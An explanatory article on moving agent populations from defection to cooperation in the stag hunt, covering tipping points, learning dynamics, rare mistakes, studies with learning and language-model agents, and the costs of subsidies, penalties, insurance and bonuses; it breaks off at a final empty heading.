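# How to move a population of agents from defection to cooperation in a stag hunt

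## The stag hunt and the tipping point between defection and cooperation

A stag hunt is a game in which each player chooses between a cooperative action, which has a high payoff only if others choose it too, and a safe action, which has a positive payoff whatever the others do. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a group of hunters can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post, but any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. Game theorists call the cooperative action "stag" and the safe one, which counts as defecting, "hare". Everyone does best if all choose stag, but a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing.

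Many ordinary situations have this structure. David Hume wrote of two men in a boat with an oar each, and Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt* that a man who rows while the other rests loses his effort. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) adds the farmer who takes produce to market, which is worth the trip only if other traders come, and the worker whose effort in a team is wasted unless enough colleagues also make an effort. The players can be people, firms, states, or computer programs that learn from the rewards they receive.

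When a large population plays the game repeatedly with randomly matched partners, everyone can go on hunting hare indefinitely, even if every agent knows that they would all do better hunting stag. To move the population to stag, a planner has to intervene. The planner is whoever designs the intervention, such as a platform operator, a regulator, or a developer who trains the agents. How strongly the planner has to intervene, and whether the population keeps hunting stag after the intervention ends, depend largely on one number, the tipping point.

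### The game and its two equilibria

In the example below, the payoffs go to the player who chooses the row, and each agent meets one partner at a time. Larger hunting parties also have tipping points.

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You play stag** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **You play hare** | c = 3 | d = 2 |

Hunting hare yields 3 against a stag hunter and 2 against another hare hunter, because two hare hunters compete for hares. In the main version Skyrms discusses, hare yields 3 in both cases, but he also counts the variation here as a stag hunt.

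A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, since a player who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since a player who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 2. For the same reasons, a whole population is in equilibrium when everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hare.

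If the 3 were raised to a 5, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Hare would then give a higher payoff whatever the partner did, so all-stag would not be an equilibrium, and a population that reached it would not stay there. In the stag hunt, all-stag is stable once the population reaches it, so the difficulty is reaching it.

### Where the tipping point lies

Let x be the share of the population that plays stag. An agent with a random partner meets a stag player with probability x and a hare player with probability 1 − x, so on average

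- stag pays 4x + 0(1 − x) = 4x,
- hare pays 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x.

The two are equal when 3x = 2, that is, when two thirds of the population plays stag. Above two thirds stag pays more, and below it hare does. With letters in place of numbers the same steps give the tipping point

x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)),

which here is 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3. The formula also works for a single agent unsure about a single partner: playing stag is worth it only if the agent puts the chance that the partner plays stag above two thirds. There is in fact a third equilibrium, in which everyone plays stag with probability exactly two thirds, but it is hard to see anyone staying there. The slightest change in what agents expect tips them to one side or the other.

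Only two differences enter the formula: a − c, what an agent loses by hunting hare when its partner hunts stag, and d − b, what it loses by hunting stag when its partner hunts hare. If every agent whose partner hunts stag receives 10 extra, whatever it does itself, all-stag pays 14 against 2 for all-hare, but the tipping point is still 2 / (1 + 2). *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) states the general rule that adding a constant to a column of the payoff table leaves the tipping point unchanged. Making cooperation more valuable to the group therefore doesn't make it easier to reach if what an agent gains or loses by its own choice stays the same.

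A repeated prisoner's dilemma can also be a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting on a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector, and has the same two players meet again with probability 0.6 after every round. Players can use one of two strategies: "Trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good, or "All Defect", which always defects. Summed over the expected rounds, Trigger earns 7.5 against itself and 4 against All Defect, while All Defect earns 7 against Trigger and 5 against itself. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, and the formula gives a tipping point of (5 − 4) / ((7.5 − 7) + (5 − 4)), which is two thirds again. The prospect of meeting again therefore adds a good equilibrium to a game that had only a bad one, but it does not by itself lead players to cooperate.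 Repeating a stag hunt does not add a good equilibrium in this way because, as *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) notes, the best outcome is already an equilibrium of the single round.

The derivation assumes that the agents I compare myself with and the agents I play against are separate draws from the population. In many settings they overlap, because I look at how my partner did and copy the partner if the partner did better. Hauert and Miękisz work out what happens if each agent plays k partners and always plays the agent it compares itself with. When a stag player meets a hare player, the stag player gets 0 and the hare player gets 3, so the comparison starts out favoring hare. With the payoffs above, their formula puts the tipping point at 2/3 + 1/(k − 1), which is about 77% with eleven partners and about 92% with five. With four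 or fewer, the population no longer moves toward all-stag from any starting share of stag players below 100%, even though only the way agents learn from each other has changed and the payoffs are the same.

### How the population moves on either side

The formula gives the point where the better reply changes. Predicting how the population changes over time also requires a rule for how agents revise their choices. The standard rule is replicator dynamics, in which the growth rate of an action's share of the population is proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Biologists devised it for strategies that parents pass on to offspring, but the same equation describes agents who compare their payoffs with those of random others and copy anyone doing better with a probability proportional to the difference.

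Write x' for the rate at which the stag share changes. The rule says that x' equals x times the gap between the stag payoff and the population average, and a line of algebra turns this into x(1 − x) times the gap between stag and hare. The gap is 4x − (2 + x), so

x' = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split, because agents then most often meet someone playing the other strategy. The sign of 3x − 2 determines the direction of change, and it flips at x = 2/3.

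If 60% of agents start out playing stag, stag pays 2.4 and hare pays 2.6, so the share playing stag begins to fall at a rate of 0.048 per unit of time. As the share falls, stag pays even less relative to hare, and more agents switch. Solving the equation gives a share of 50% after about 1.2 units of time, 10% after 3.3 and 1% after 4.6. The average payoff falls from 2.48 at the start to 2 at the end, even though every agent that switched moved to the action that was paying better at the time.

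If 70% of the population hunts stag at the start instead, stag yields 2.8 and hare 2.7, so the share of stag hunters rises slowly, reaching 80% after 2.4 units of time and 99% after 6.6. This rise is slower than the fall toward all-hare because a hare player gains about 1 by switching when nearly everyone hunts stag, while a stag player gains about 2 by switching when nearly everyone hunts hare.

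An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a population ends in that equilibrium. The basin for all-stag is every share of stag hunters above two thirds, and the basin for all-hare is every share below. A population that starts at exactly two thirds stays there only as long as nothing disturbs it.

Small pushes therefore have no lasting effect. If a planner persuades 10% of an all-hare population to hunt stag and then stops intervening, those agents earn 0.4 each while the hare hunters earn 2.1, and they go back to hunting hare. Skyrms asks how a population following these dynamics gets from all-hare to all-stag, and replies that "the answer is that you can't!" This holds for a wide class of rules besides the replicator equation, because hunting hare earns more when nearly everyone else does it. Most interventions either move the population past the tipping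 point or move the tipping point itself.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One can judge which of the two equilibria to expect by comparing them on two standards that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined in their 1988 book on choosing among equilibria. In this game, the standards pick out different equilibria.

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. All-stag gives each player 4 and all-hare gives 2, so all-stag is payoff dominant. Risk dominance concerns an agent with no idea what its partner will do. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner equally likely to play either. Against such a partner, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, so all-hare is risk dominant. Harsanyi and Selten also express risk dominance in terms of what each player loses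 by deviating alone. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one for which the product of the two players' losses is larger. Each player loses 1 by leaving all-stag, for a product of 1, and 2 by leaving all-hare, for a product of 4.

Both calculations depend on whether the tipping point is above or below one half. If it is above one half, hunting stag is not worthwhile with a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and all-hare has the larger basin of attraction. In the running example, the basin of all-hare is twice as large as that of all-stag. The tipping point can also be below one half. Hauert and Miękisz show that if a hare is worth the same whoever else is hunting, and a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, the tipping point equals the value of the hare, so stag is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant whenever a hare is worth less than 1/2.

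Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though van Damme and Carlsson remark that they knew the justification was questionable. By 1995 Harsanyi had changed his mind and made risk dominance the criterion. The case for payoff dominance is that sensible players know they would agree on all-stag if they could talk, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this argument assumes the collective rationality it is supposed to explain. They give the example of a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting together is clearly better than declining together, but van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk it over. Someone who cares only about expected money should accept only if they are at least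 90% sure that the stranger will.

I find the bet a persuasive argument that the size of the risk has to matter, but people don't always follow risk dominance. Subjects in experiments often fail to coordinate on the better equilibrium, though in some experiments people hunt stag even when it is risky. Risk dominance is good at predicting the behaviour of simple agents that adapt and sometimes make mistakes.

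### Rare mistakes and the long run

Under replicator dynamics, a population's starting point determines whether it ends up cooperating or defecting. Real agents also make mistakes, experiment and misread one another, and in a finite population enough of these deviations at once can push it across the tipping point. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models this process. Agents move toward whichever action currently has the higher payoff, and in every period each agent also has a small probability of switching at random.

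Take 100 agents, all hunting hare. If 66 of them slip into stag at once, the stag share is 66%, hare still pays more, and the population falls back. If 67 slip, stag pays more and the rest follow. In the other direction, 34 slips are enough to leave all-stag, because they bring the stag share down to 66%. (Leaving out the games an agent would play against itself, as the 1993 model does, changes the counts to 68 and 33.)

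Suppose each agent independently makes a mistake with a small probability ε. The probability of escaping all-hare is then on the order of ε⁶⁷, and the probability of escaping all-stag is on the order of ε³⁴. As ε shrinks, escapes from all-stag become arbitrarily more likely than escapes from all-hare, so the share of time the population spends in all-stag goes to zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not go to zero as ε does. Only all-hare meets this condition here, and in this model the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the stochastically stable one.

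*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) reached a matching result with agents who know much less. Each agent looks at an incomplete sample of recent games, plays the best reply to what it saw, and occasionally makes a mistake. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) applies this model to the payoffs used here. Without mistakes, the population settles on either all-stag or all-hare, and all-stag is more likely if the history contains more stag hunting. With rare mistakes, the history stops mattering and the population settles on all-hare.

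The risk that random slips will tip a group out of cooperation depends heavily on the group's size. Suppose that in every round each agent gives the best reply to the previous round and then slips with probability 10%. Ten agents need 4 slips to leave all-stag, which happens about once in 80 rounds, and 7 slips to leave all-hare, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. Such a group spends more than 99.9% of its time at or near all-hare. With 100 agents, all-hare still lasts longer than all-stag, but all-stag now lasts around 14 billion rounds on average. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits the economist Glenn Ellison with the general point that these waiting times can be enormous. In a large, well-mixed population, independent slips will therefore not move the group out of either state on any timescale a planner cares about. Agents that share a fault, such as copies of one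 program after a bad update, can all slip together, so these waiting times don't apply to them.

The prediction also depends on how mistake rates vary between states. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that any stable state can be the long-run outcome if the mistake rates are chosen to suit it. In the example, agents might make mistakes at rate ε in all-hare but only at rate ε² in all-stag, perhaps because agents who are doing well experiment less. The probability of leaving all-stag is then of order ε^68, against ε^67 for leaving all-hare, so all-stag becomes the stochastically stable state.

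Changing how agents learn can also reverse the result. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) reviews a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which each agent plays one random partner, and agents then compare the average payoffs of the two actions and imitate the better one. If two agents choose stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, and the others start copying them. With 100 agents and the payoffs above, 2 mistakes can be enough to leave all-hare, while leaving all-stag takes at least 21, so all-stag prevails in the long run. But Miękisz shows that if the mistake rate stays fixed and the population grows large enough, hare takes over again, because lucky pairings average out in a big population.

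### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" has two meanings in this subject. In government and economics, it is a rule the planner adopts, such as a payment to everyone who hunts stag. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, it is an agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

A designer can work on the planner's rule or the agents' decision rule. The planner's rule can change the payoffs, which moves the tipping point, or temporarily hold up the share of agents hunting stag. The decision rule determines how many others an agent samples, whether it copies successful neighbours or works out a best reply, how often it experiments, and whose payoffs it counts. With identical payoffs, a population needs 67 slips to escape all-hare under one learning rule and 2 under another. A regulator dealing with people or firms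 can mostly set only the planner's rule, while a developer who trains a population of software agents can set both.

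## Reading the population before choosing an intervention

An intervention that works on one population can fail on another with the same payoffs, because the two may start with different shares of stag hunters or learn in different ways. A planner can find out most of what matters in advance by answering five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Do the payoffs form a stag hunt at all?
2. Where is the tipping point?
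3. What share of the agents plays stag now?
4. How do the agents revise their choices?
5. What can the planner change?

### Checking the payoffs

A stag hunt requires a > c ≥ d > b, which is 4 > 3 ≥ 2 > 0 in the running example. Whether cooperation can last depends on whether a exceeds c. If c exceeds a, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a planner can pay everyone to hunt stag, but they will go back to hare once the payments stop. With c raised from 3 to 5, the tipping-point formula gives 2 / (−1 + 2) = 2, a share of 200%, so no number of stag hunters is enough to sustain cooperation.

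The comparison between d and b determines whether there is a problem to solve. If hunting stag alone paid 2.5, more than the 2 from hunting hare together, stag would be the better choice whatever share of the population hunted it, and agents would switch to it without intervention. If both comparisons are reversed, say with c = 5 and b = 3, the formula still returns 50%, but the population settles at that even split instead of tipping away from it, because each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. Hauert and Miękisz discuss this case as the Snowdrift game, in which two drivers sit on either side of a snowdrift and each would rather the other shovelled it.

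The relevant payoffs are the ones agents act on, which may differ from the ones on paper. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) argues that early human hunters cared so much about their reputation that they would rather be cheated than cheat. Deserting a partner who keeps hunting stag is then even worse than hunting stag alone. In the running example, that could mean lowering c from 3 to −1, which moves the tipping point from 67% to about 29%. The paper assumes this reputational penalty and doesn't measure it, but a planner who ignored a real penalty would badly overestimate the difficulty of reaching cooperation.

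### Tipping points in groups

Many hunts need more than two hunters. Suppose a hunt among N agents succeeds if at least M of them play stag, and each of the others plays stag with probability q. An agent that hunts stag gets the good payoff only if at least M − 1 of the other N − 1 do the same. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, treat the others as choosing independently, so the chance of success, S, is a binomial sum:

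S = Σ C(N − 1, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, for k from M − 1 to N − 1.

Hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare when S times the payoff of a successful hunt, plus (1 − S) times the payoff of a failed one, is at least the payoff from hunting hare. The group's tipping point is the value of q at which the two sides are equal.

The strictest case is unanimity. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) uses a ten-player game in which a stag hunter gets 20 if all ten hunt stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 12. If each of the other nine hunts stag with probability q, stag is at least as good as hare when 20q⁹ ≥ 12, or q ≥ 0.945. Even at q = 0.9, all nine join only 39% of the time, and a stag hunter gets 7.7 on average. With the same payoffs and only two players, the tipping point would be 60%.

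Liu and colleagues use a more forgiving game. Five agents play, three stag hunters are enough, and stag pays 4 on success and 0 on failure against a certain 2 for hare. An agent now needs at least an even chance that two or more of the other four join, and 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³ reaches one half at q ≈ 0.386. Keeping these payoffs and changing only the number of hunters required gives:

| Stag hunters required, out of five | Tipping point |
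|---|---|
| 1 | none: stag always pays more |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 84% |

If a planner can redesign the task to tolerate one more absentee, the tipping point falls by more than 20 percentage points, even though no one's payoff rises.

These figures assume that the others choose independently, which copies of one program may not do. If the nine others in the unanimity game always act alike, all hunting stag with probability q and all hunting hare otherwise, the condition becomes 20q ≥ 12, and the tipping point drops from 94.5% to 60%. In the five-player game, the same change raises it from 39% to 50%, because the agent can no longer count on two of the four hunting stag by chance. This may partly explain why Ilami and Heydari's ten copies of one language model reached all-stag almost regardless of what they could observe about each other.

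In a group game, the payoff check should also cover whether agents that hunt hare get a share of the stag. In both games above, they don't. If they did, and kept their hare as well, all-stag would not be an equilibrium. In a group of five that needs three stag hunters, for example, any one of the five could switch to hare without spoiling the hunt and earn more.

### Estimating the current share

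Small errors in the estimated share matter most near the tipping point. If 70 agents in a random sample of 100 play stag, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points, so the true share could be 61% or 79%. In the running example, a population starting at 61% collapses to all-hare, while one starting at 79% climbs to all-stag. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes a sample of about 900. A planner who can't observe that many agents does better to assume the share is below the tipping point. If that assumption is wrong, the population gets some support it didn't need, whereas wrongly assuming the share is above the tipping point can make the whole transition fail.

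Agents also have to estimate the share, and they base their choices on that estimate. Liu and colleagues describe three methods. The simplest is to count, so if one of three visible agents reports stag, the estimate is 33%. The second method combines the count with the agent's previous estimate. With the settings they use, an agent whose last estimate was 80% averages it with a neutral 50% to get 65%, then counts that as two extra observations, which gives (2 × 0.65 + 1) / (2 + 3) = 46%. In the five-player game, an agent using the first method would hunt hare and an agent using the second would hunt stag, even though both saw the same three reports. The third method also gives more weight to agents whose past reports matched how the hunt turned out.

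When agents have no history, there is no share of hunters to count, so what matters is what they expect. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, the basins of attraction are regions of agents' beliefs. If two agents each think the chance that their partner will hunt is above the tipping point, both hunt, each sees the other hunting, and their confidence grows. Asking agents what they expect others to do is a better measurement here than waiting to see what they do.

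Untrained software agents are a simpler case. A learner that starts out acting at random plays stag about half the time, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the tipping point is above or below one half. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that learners using policy gradients, which shift probability toward actions that have earned more, very rarely find the stag equilibrium when hunting stag alone has a very low payoff. With that paper's payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for hare against stag and 1 for a shared hare, a payoff of −10 for hunting stag alone would put the tipping point at 11/12, far above the learners' starting rate of about one half.

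If the agents form two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, or if two programs train only against each other, the planner needs to know the share of stag on each side, because the outcome depends on both. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) gives the exact boundary for a tipping point of two thirds. If one side starts at 50%, the other has to start above 81% for the pair to reach all-stag, but if one side starts at 90%, 36% is enough for the other. A planner who can influence only one side can therefore sometimes move both to all-stag. Of all possible pairs of starting shares, 26.4% lead to all-stag and the rest to all-hare, compared with 33% and 67% of starting shares in a single population.

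### How the agents learn

The tipping point predicts the outcome for agents who respond to average payoffs across the whole population. Real learners see only a few partners or play only a few games before they change strategy. Even if the payoffs stay the same, this can shrink the basin of attraction of all-stag, sometimes to nothing.

Suppose each agent looks at k others at random and plays the best reply to what it saw. In the running example it hunts stag only if more than two thirds of its sample did. With a sample of two, both have to be stag hunters, which happens with probability x². Since x² is smaller than x at every share between 0 and 1, stag loses ground from any starting point short of 100%. Working out the same comparison for other sample sizes gives:

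| Others observed | Stag hunters needed in the sample | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | none: all-hare from any start below 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 4 | 87% |
| 10 | 7 | 73% |
| everyone | more than two thirds | 67% |

The numbers change unevenly with sample size because a sample contains only whole agents, and four out of five is a stricter requirement than three out of four. With a sample of three, two stag hunters leave the agent indifferent, and the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie.

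Small samples can also favor stag. An action is 1/k-dominant if it is the best reply whenever at least a fraction 1/k of the others play it. William Sandholm proved in 2001 that if agents sample k others, with k at least 2, a large population converges almost surely on the 1/k-dominant action from any fixed positive starting share. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) builds on this result. With k = 2, hare is the 1/k-dominant action in the running example. But if the planner lowers the tipping point to just under one half, stag becomes the 1/k-dominant action, and a population that would have abandoned stag from a 99% share now adopts it from a 1% share. With large samples, the usual picture returns, and populations end in one of the two pure equilibria from almost every start, as Kaniovski and Young showed in 1995 and *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*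 (2023) recounts.

Some agents don't observe others but try each action and keep whichever paid more. Bairagya and Chakraborty study agents who try each action once. In their modified game, where deserting a stag hunter is the worst outcome, stag pays more with probability x(2 − x), where x is the share of stag hunters. This is always more than x, so the population reaches all-stag from any start above zero. The result does not carry over to an ordinary stag hunt. In the running example, stag pays more only if the stag trial met a stag hunter, which has probability x, so on average the share does not change. If agents try each action twice and toss a coin when the totals tie, the share falls from every starting point.

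Chance plays a similar role when agents play only a few games before the population updates. In *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 agents with payoffs of 6, 0, 5 and 1, which put the tipping point at one half stag hunters. After every s games, the simulation copied one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its earnings, and deleted another at random. When s was large, the dividing line was one half, as expected. With s = 1, the population of 100 went to all-hare unless almost everyone started as a stag hunter, and the population of 1,000 went to all-hare from every mixed start.

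The reason is that when a stag hunter meets a hare hunter in a single game, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter is certain to be copied. A stag hunter gets copied only if both players hunted stag, which has probability x², while random deletion removes a stag hunter with probability x. The same arithmetic applies to agents who sample two others. It also applies to the running example, because the lone stag hunter earns 0 there too. A planner who controls the training schedule can counteract the effect by letting agents play more games between updates.

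Whom agents imitate also matters in finite populations. Hauert and Miękisz simulated 100 agents with four partners each, where a shared stag was worth 1, a lone stag hunter got 0 and a hare was worth a fixed amount. Agents copied whoever had the higher payoff, however small the difference, with an error rate of 0.001. When agents could copy anyone in the population, stag prevailed in the long run if a hare was worth less than 1/2. When they compared themselves only with their own partners, stag prevailed only if a hare was worth less than 1/4, and between 1/4 and 1/2 the population spent about half its time in the stag state and half in the hare state.

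### Agents that dislike risk

Hunting stag is a gamble on the partner, so an agent's attitude to risk affects its tipping point even if the payoffs stay the same. A common model, also used in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026), values a gamble at −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θ × payoff)], where E is the average over what the partner might do and θ measures risk aversion. At θ = 0.5, a coin flip between 4 and 0 is worth about 1.1 to the agent instead of 2. In the running example, setting the value of stag equal to the value of hare gives a tipping point of 72% at θ = 0.1, 88% at θ = 0.5 and 96% at θ = 1.

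Gonzales and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a 9 × 9 grid, where they collected resources and then played a stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 2 and 2. The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and reached a joint return near 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare, with a return near 20. When the experimenters made an agent's partner sometimes ignore its training and repeat a fixed action, the hare hunters kept most of their return, but the stag hunters lost much of theirs.

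*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) reports the same pattern in another grid game, where the safe option was gathering plants. Every baseline algorithm ended up chasing the stag, while the risk-averse one gathered plants. When the two kinds of agent met, the stag repeatedly caught the agents that chased it alone. Training for robustness against unreliable partners can therefore leave a population in all-hare, so a developer who wants both robustness and cooperation has to check for this.

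*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) appears to find the opposite. It paired reinforcement learners over 50,000 rounds of a stag hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 1, where the tipping point is one half. Two learners that maximized expected reward settled on hare when they had no memory of earlier rounds, and played each action about half the time when they could remember the last two rounds. Most pairings that included an agent with human-like loss aversion reached stag.

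Loss aversion probably wasn't the cause, since it changed an agent's choice in at most about 0.4% of decisions in the stag hunt. The loss-averse agents also differed in other ways. One type knew the payoff table and assumed that its partner would give the best reply to whatever it did. Because the best reply to stag is stag, stag was the obvious choice for that type. The experiment is better evidence that an agent's model of its partner matters than that loss aversion helps.

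A planner who doesn't know the agents' learning rule can test for it by showing them different shares of stag hunters and recording their choices. An agent that always best-responds to the share it sees should never hunt stag below the tipping point and always hunt it above. Liu and colleagues collected 2,852 such decisions from seven language models. The best reply to a simple count matched 82.9% of the models' choices, and the best replies to two more elaborate estimates matched only slightly more, 84.6% and 85.0%.

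However, the average response was gradual. Going from no visible stag hunters to all stag hunters raised the probability of choosing stag by only about 50 percentage points. One model, Llama-3.1-8b, matched the best reply only about 62% of the time and showed no clear threshold. For a population of such agents, a calculated tipping point is at best a rough guide, so a planner needs the measured response curve.

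### What the planner can change

The last question is which parts of the situation can be changed. For groups of language-model agents, Ilami and Heydari list the agents' roles, training, communication, and payoffs, who interacts with whom, and what each agent can observe about the others. They point out that the task often determines who interacts with whom, as in a supply chain, so an operator may be able to change what agents see but not whom they deal with. A regulator of independent firms can usually change payoffs and information but not training.

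A planner can move a population out of all-hare only by pushing the share of stag hunters past the tipping point, lowering the tipping point below the current share, or removing the all-hare equilibrium.

Raising the share of agents who hunt stag doesn't change the game's payoffs, so support can end once the share is safely above two thirds. How hard it is to raise the share depends on where it starts. When a share x of agents hunt stag, the payoff from hunting hare is 2 − 3x higher than the payoff from hunting stag. A planner therefore has to make up a difference of 2 when no agents hunt stag, 0.5 when half do, and nothing when more than two thirds do.

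Moving the tipping point requires changing a − c or d − b. Raising the payoff of a lone stag hunter from 0 to above 0.5 lowers the tipping point below 60%, so a population where 60% of the agents already hunt stag then moves to all-stag by itself. The same change does not help a population where only 10% do.

To remove the all-hare equilibrium, the planner has to make stag the better choice even for an agent who expects to hunt it alone. In the running example, this means raising b above 2. Agents who hunt stag unconditionally can have the same effect. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) shows that the trap disappears once their share of the population exceeds the tipping point, because the share of agents hunting stag can then never fall low enough for hare to pay more.

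Which interventions can work depends on the learning rule as much as on the payoffs. For example, when each agent observes two others, the running example's payoffs lead it to hunt stag only if both are stag hunters. If a planner raises the share of stag hunters to 90% and then withdraws, the share will fall, because only 81% of agents see two stag hunters. If the planner instead raises the lone hunter's payoff to slightly more than 1, the tipping point drops below one half. Seeing one stag hunter is then enough, and a few initial stag hunters can convert everyone else.

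## Subsidies, insurance and penalties

A planner who can pay or fine agents can change either of the two differences that set the tipping point, a − c and d − b. The main options are a subsidy for hunting stag, a penalty for hunting hare, insurance that pays stag hunters when their hunt fails, and a bonus that pays them when it succeeds. All four lower the tipping point, but they differ in how far they can lower it and what they cost once the population has switched to stag.

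### How each payment moves the tipping point

A subsidy s raises the payoff to stag whatever the partner does, so a becomes 4 + s and b becomes s. The tipping point is then (2 − s) / ((1 + s) + (2 − s)), or (2 − s)/3. A penalty of the same size on hare lowers c to 3 − s and d to 2 − s. This changes a − c and d − b by the same amounts as the subsidy does, so the tipping point is again (2 − s)/3.

Insurance raises only b, the payoff to a lone stag hunter, and gives (2 − s)/(3 − s). A success bonus r raises only a, and gives 2/(3 + r). The amounts needed to reach a given tipping point are:

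| Target tipping point | Subsidy or penalty | Insurance | Success bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.89 | 17 |
| 0% (all-hare disappears) | 2 | 2 | impossible |

Each of these payments must, on average, cover hare's payoff advantage over stag, 2 − 3x. Stag hunters collect the subsidy every time, the insurance with probability 1 − x and the bonus with probability x. When x is 50%, the insurance and the bonus each pay out half the time, so each must be twice as large as the subsidy.

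A success bonus cannot move a population out of all-hare, because no hunt succeeds there and an agent that switches to stag alone earns nothing, however large the bonus is. Even with a bonus of 17, a population with 5% stag hunters would slide back to all-hare. A subsidy, penalty or insurance payment of more than 2 removes all-hare as an equilibrium.

Learners that begin by acting at random need a target of roughly one half, but that target alone does not help a population stuck with everyone hunting hare.

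### What each payment costs

Suppose the planner sets each payment at the level that brings the tipping point to one half. The average cost per agent per round then depends on how many agents hunt stag:

| | All-hare | Half hunt stag | All-stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.5 (agents pay) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Insurance of 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Success bonus of 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

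Once everyone hunts stag, insurance and penalties cost the planner nothing, because no hunt fails and nobody hunts hare, while the subsidy and the bonus cost the most. All-stag gives each agent 2 more than all-hare, and the bonus costs the planner half of that gain. Since all-stag sustains itself, the planner can try to withdraw the subsidy or bonus later.

Moving a population out of all-hare takes larger payments. Suppose 1% of agents hunt stag, the planner offers 2.5, and agents play one round per unit of time under replicator dynamics. The subsidy brings the population to 99% stag after about 7 units of time. By then the planner has spent 4.6 per agent, and it goes on spending about 2.5 per agent per round. Insurance takes about 13 units of time because it pays nothing to stag hunters who meet each other, but it costs 3.4 per agent by then and almost nothing afterwards. The penalty works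 as fast as the subsidy and costs the planner only enforcement, but agents lose 13.6 each in fines on the way. A planner who counts the agents' welfare as well as the budget will probably prefer insurance here.

A planner may have to pay less than that if the agents understand the offer and respond to it without first trying it out. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who can't change the rules of a game but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. They assume only that players avoid a strategy if another always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The outsider can then secure an outcome at zero cost exactly when it is an equilibrium of the original game. In the running example, the outsider promises 2 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag then earns 4 instead of the 3 from hunting hare if the partner hunts stag, and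 either choice earns 2 if the partner hunts hare. Both players therefore choose stag, and the outsider pays nothing.

If hare against stag paid 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the same outcome would cost 1 per player in every round, because the outsider would have to match the gain from switching to hare. The zero cost therefore depends on the game being a stag hunt. Monderer and Tennenholtz also state that they assume the outsider can observe the actions and the players believe the outsider will pay. Agents that learn only from the rewards they receive can't respond to a promise, so the planner has to pay out during the change, as in the calculation above.

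Insurance also commits the planner to paying out whenever a stag hunt fails. If a bad update made 30% of an all-stag population hunt hare, insurance of 2.5 would cost about 0.5 per agent per round until they recovered. The payouts can be larger in bigger hunts. In Ilami and Heydari's ten-player game, stag pays 20 only if all ten join, and hare always pays 12. If one agent didn't join, insurance of 12 for the other nine would cost the planner 108 in that round, more than the 80 that the group gains when everyone hunts stag instead of hare. Smaller payments do little to lower the tipping point, which falls from 94.5% to 91% with a payment of 6 and to 78% with a payment of 11.

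### Does lowering the tipping point change what people do?

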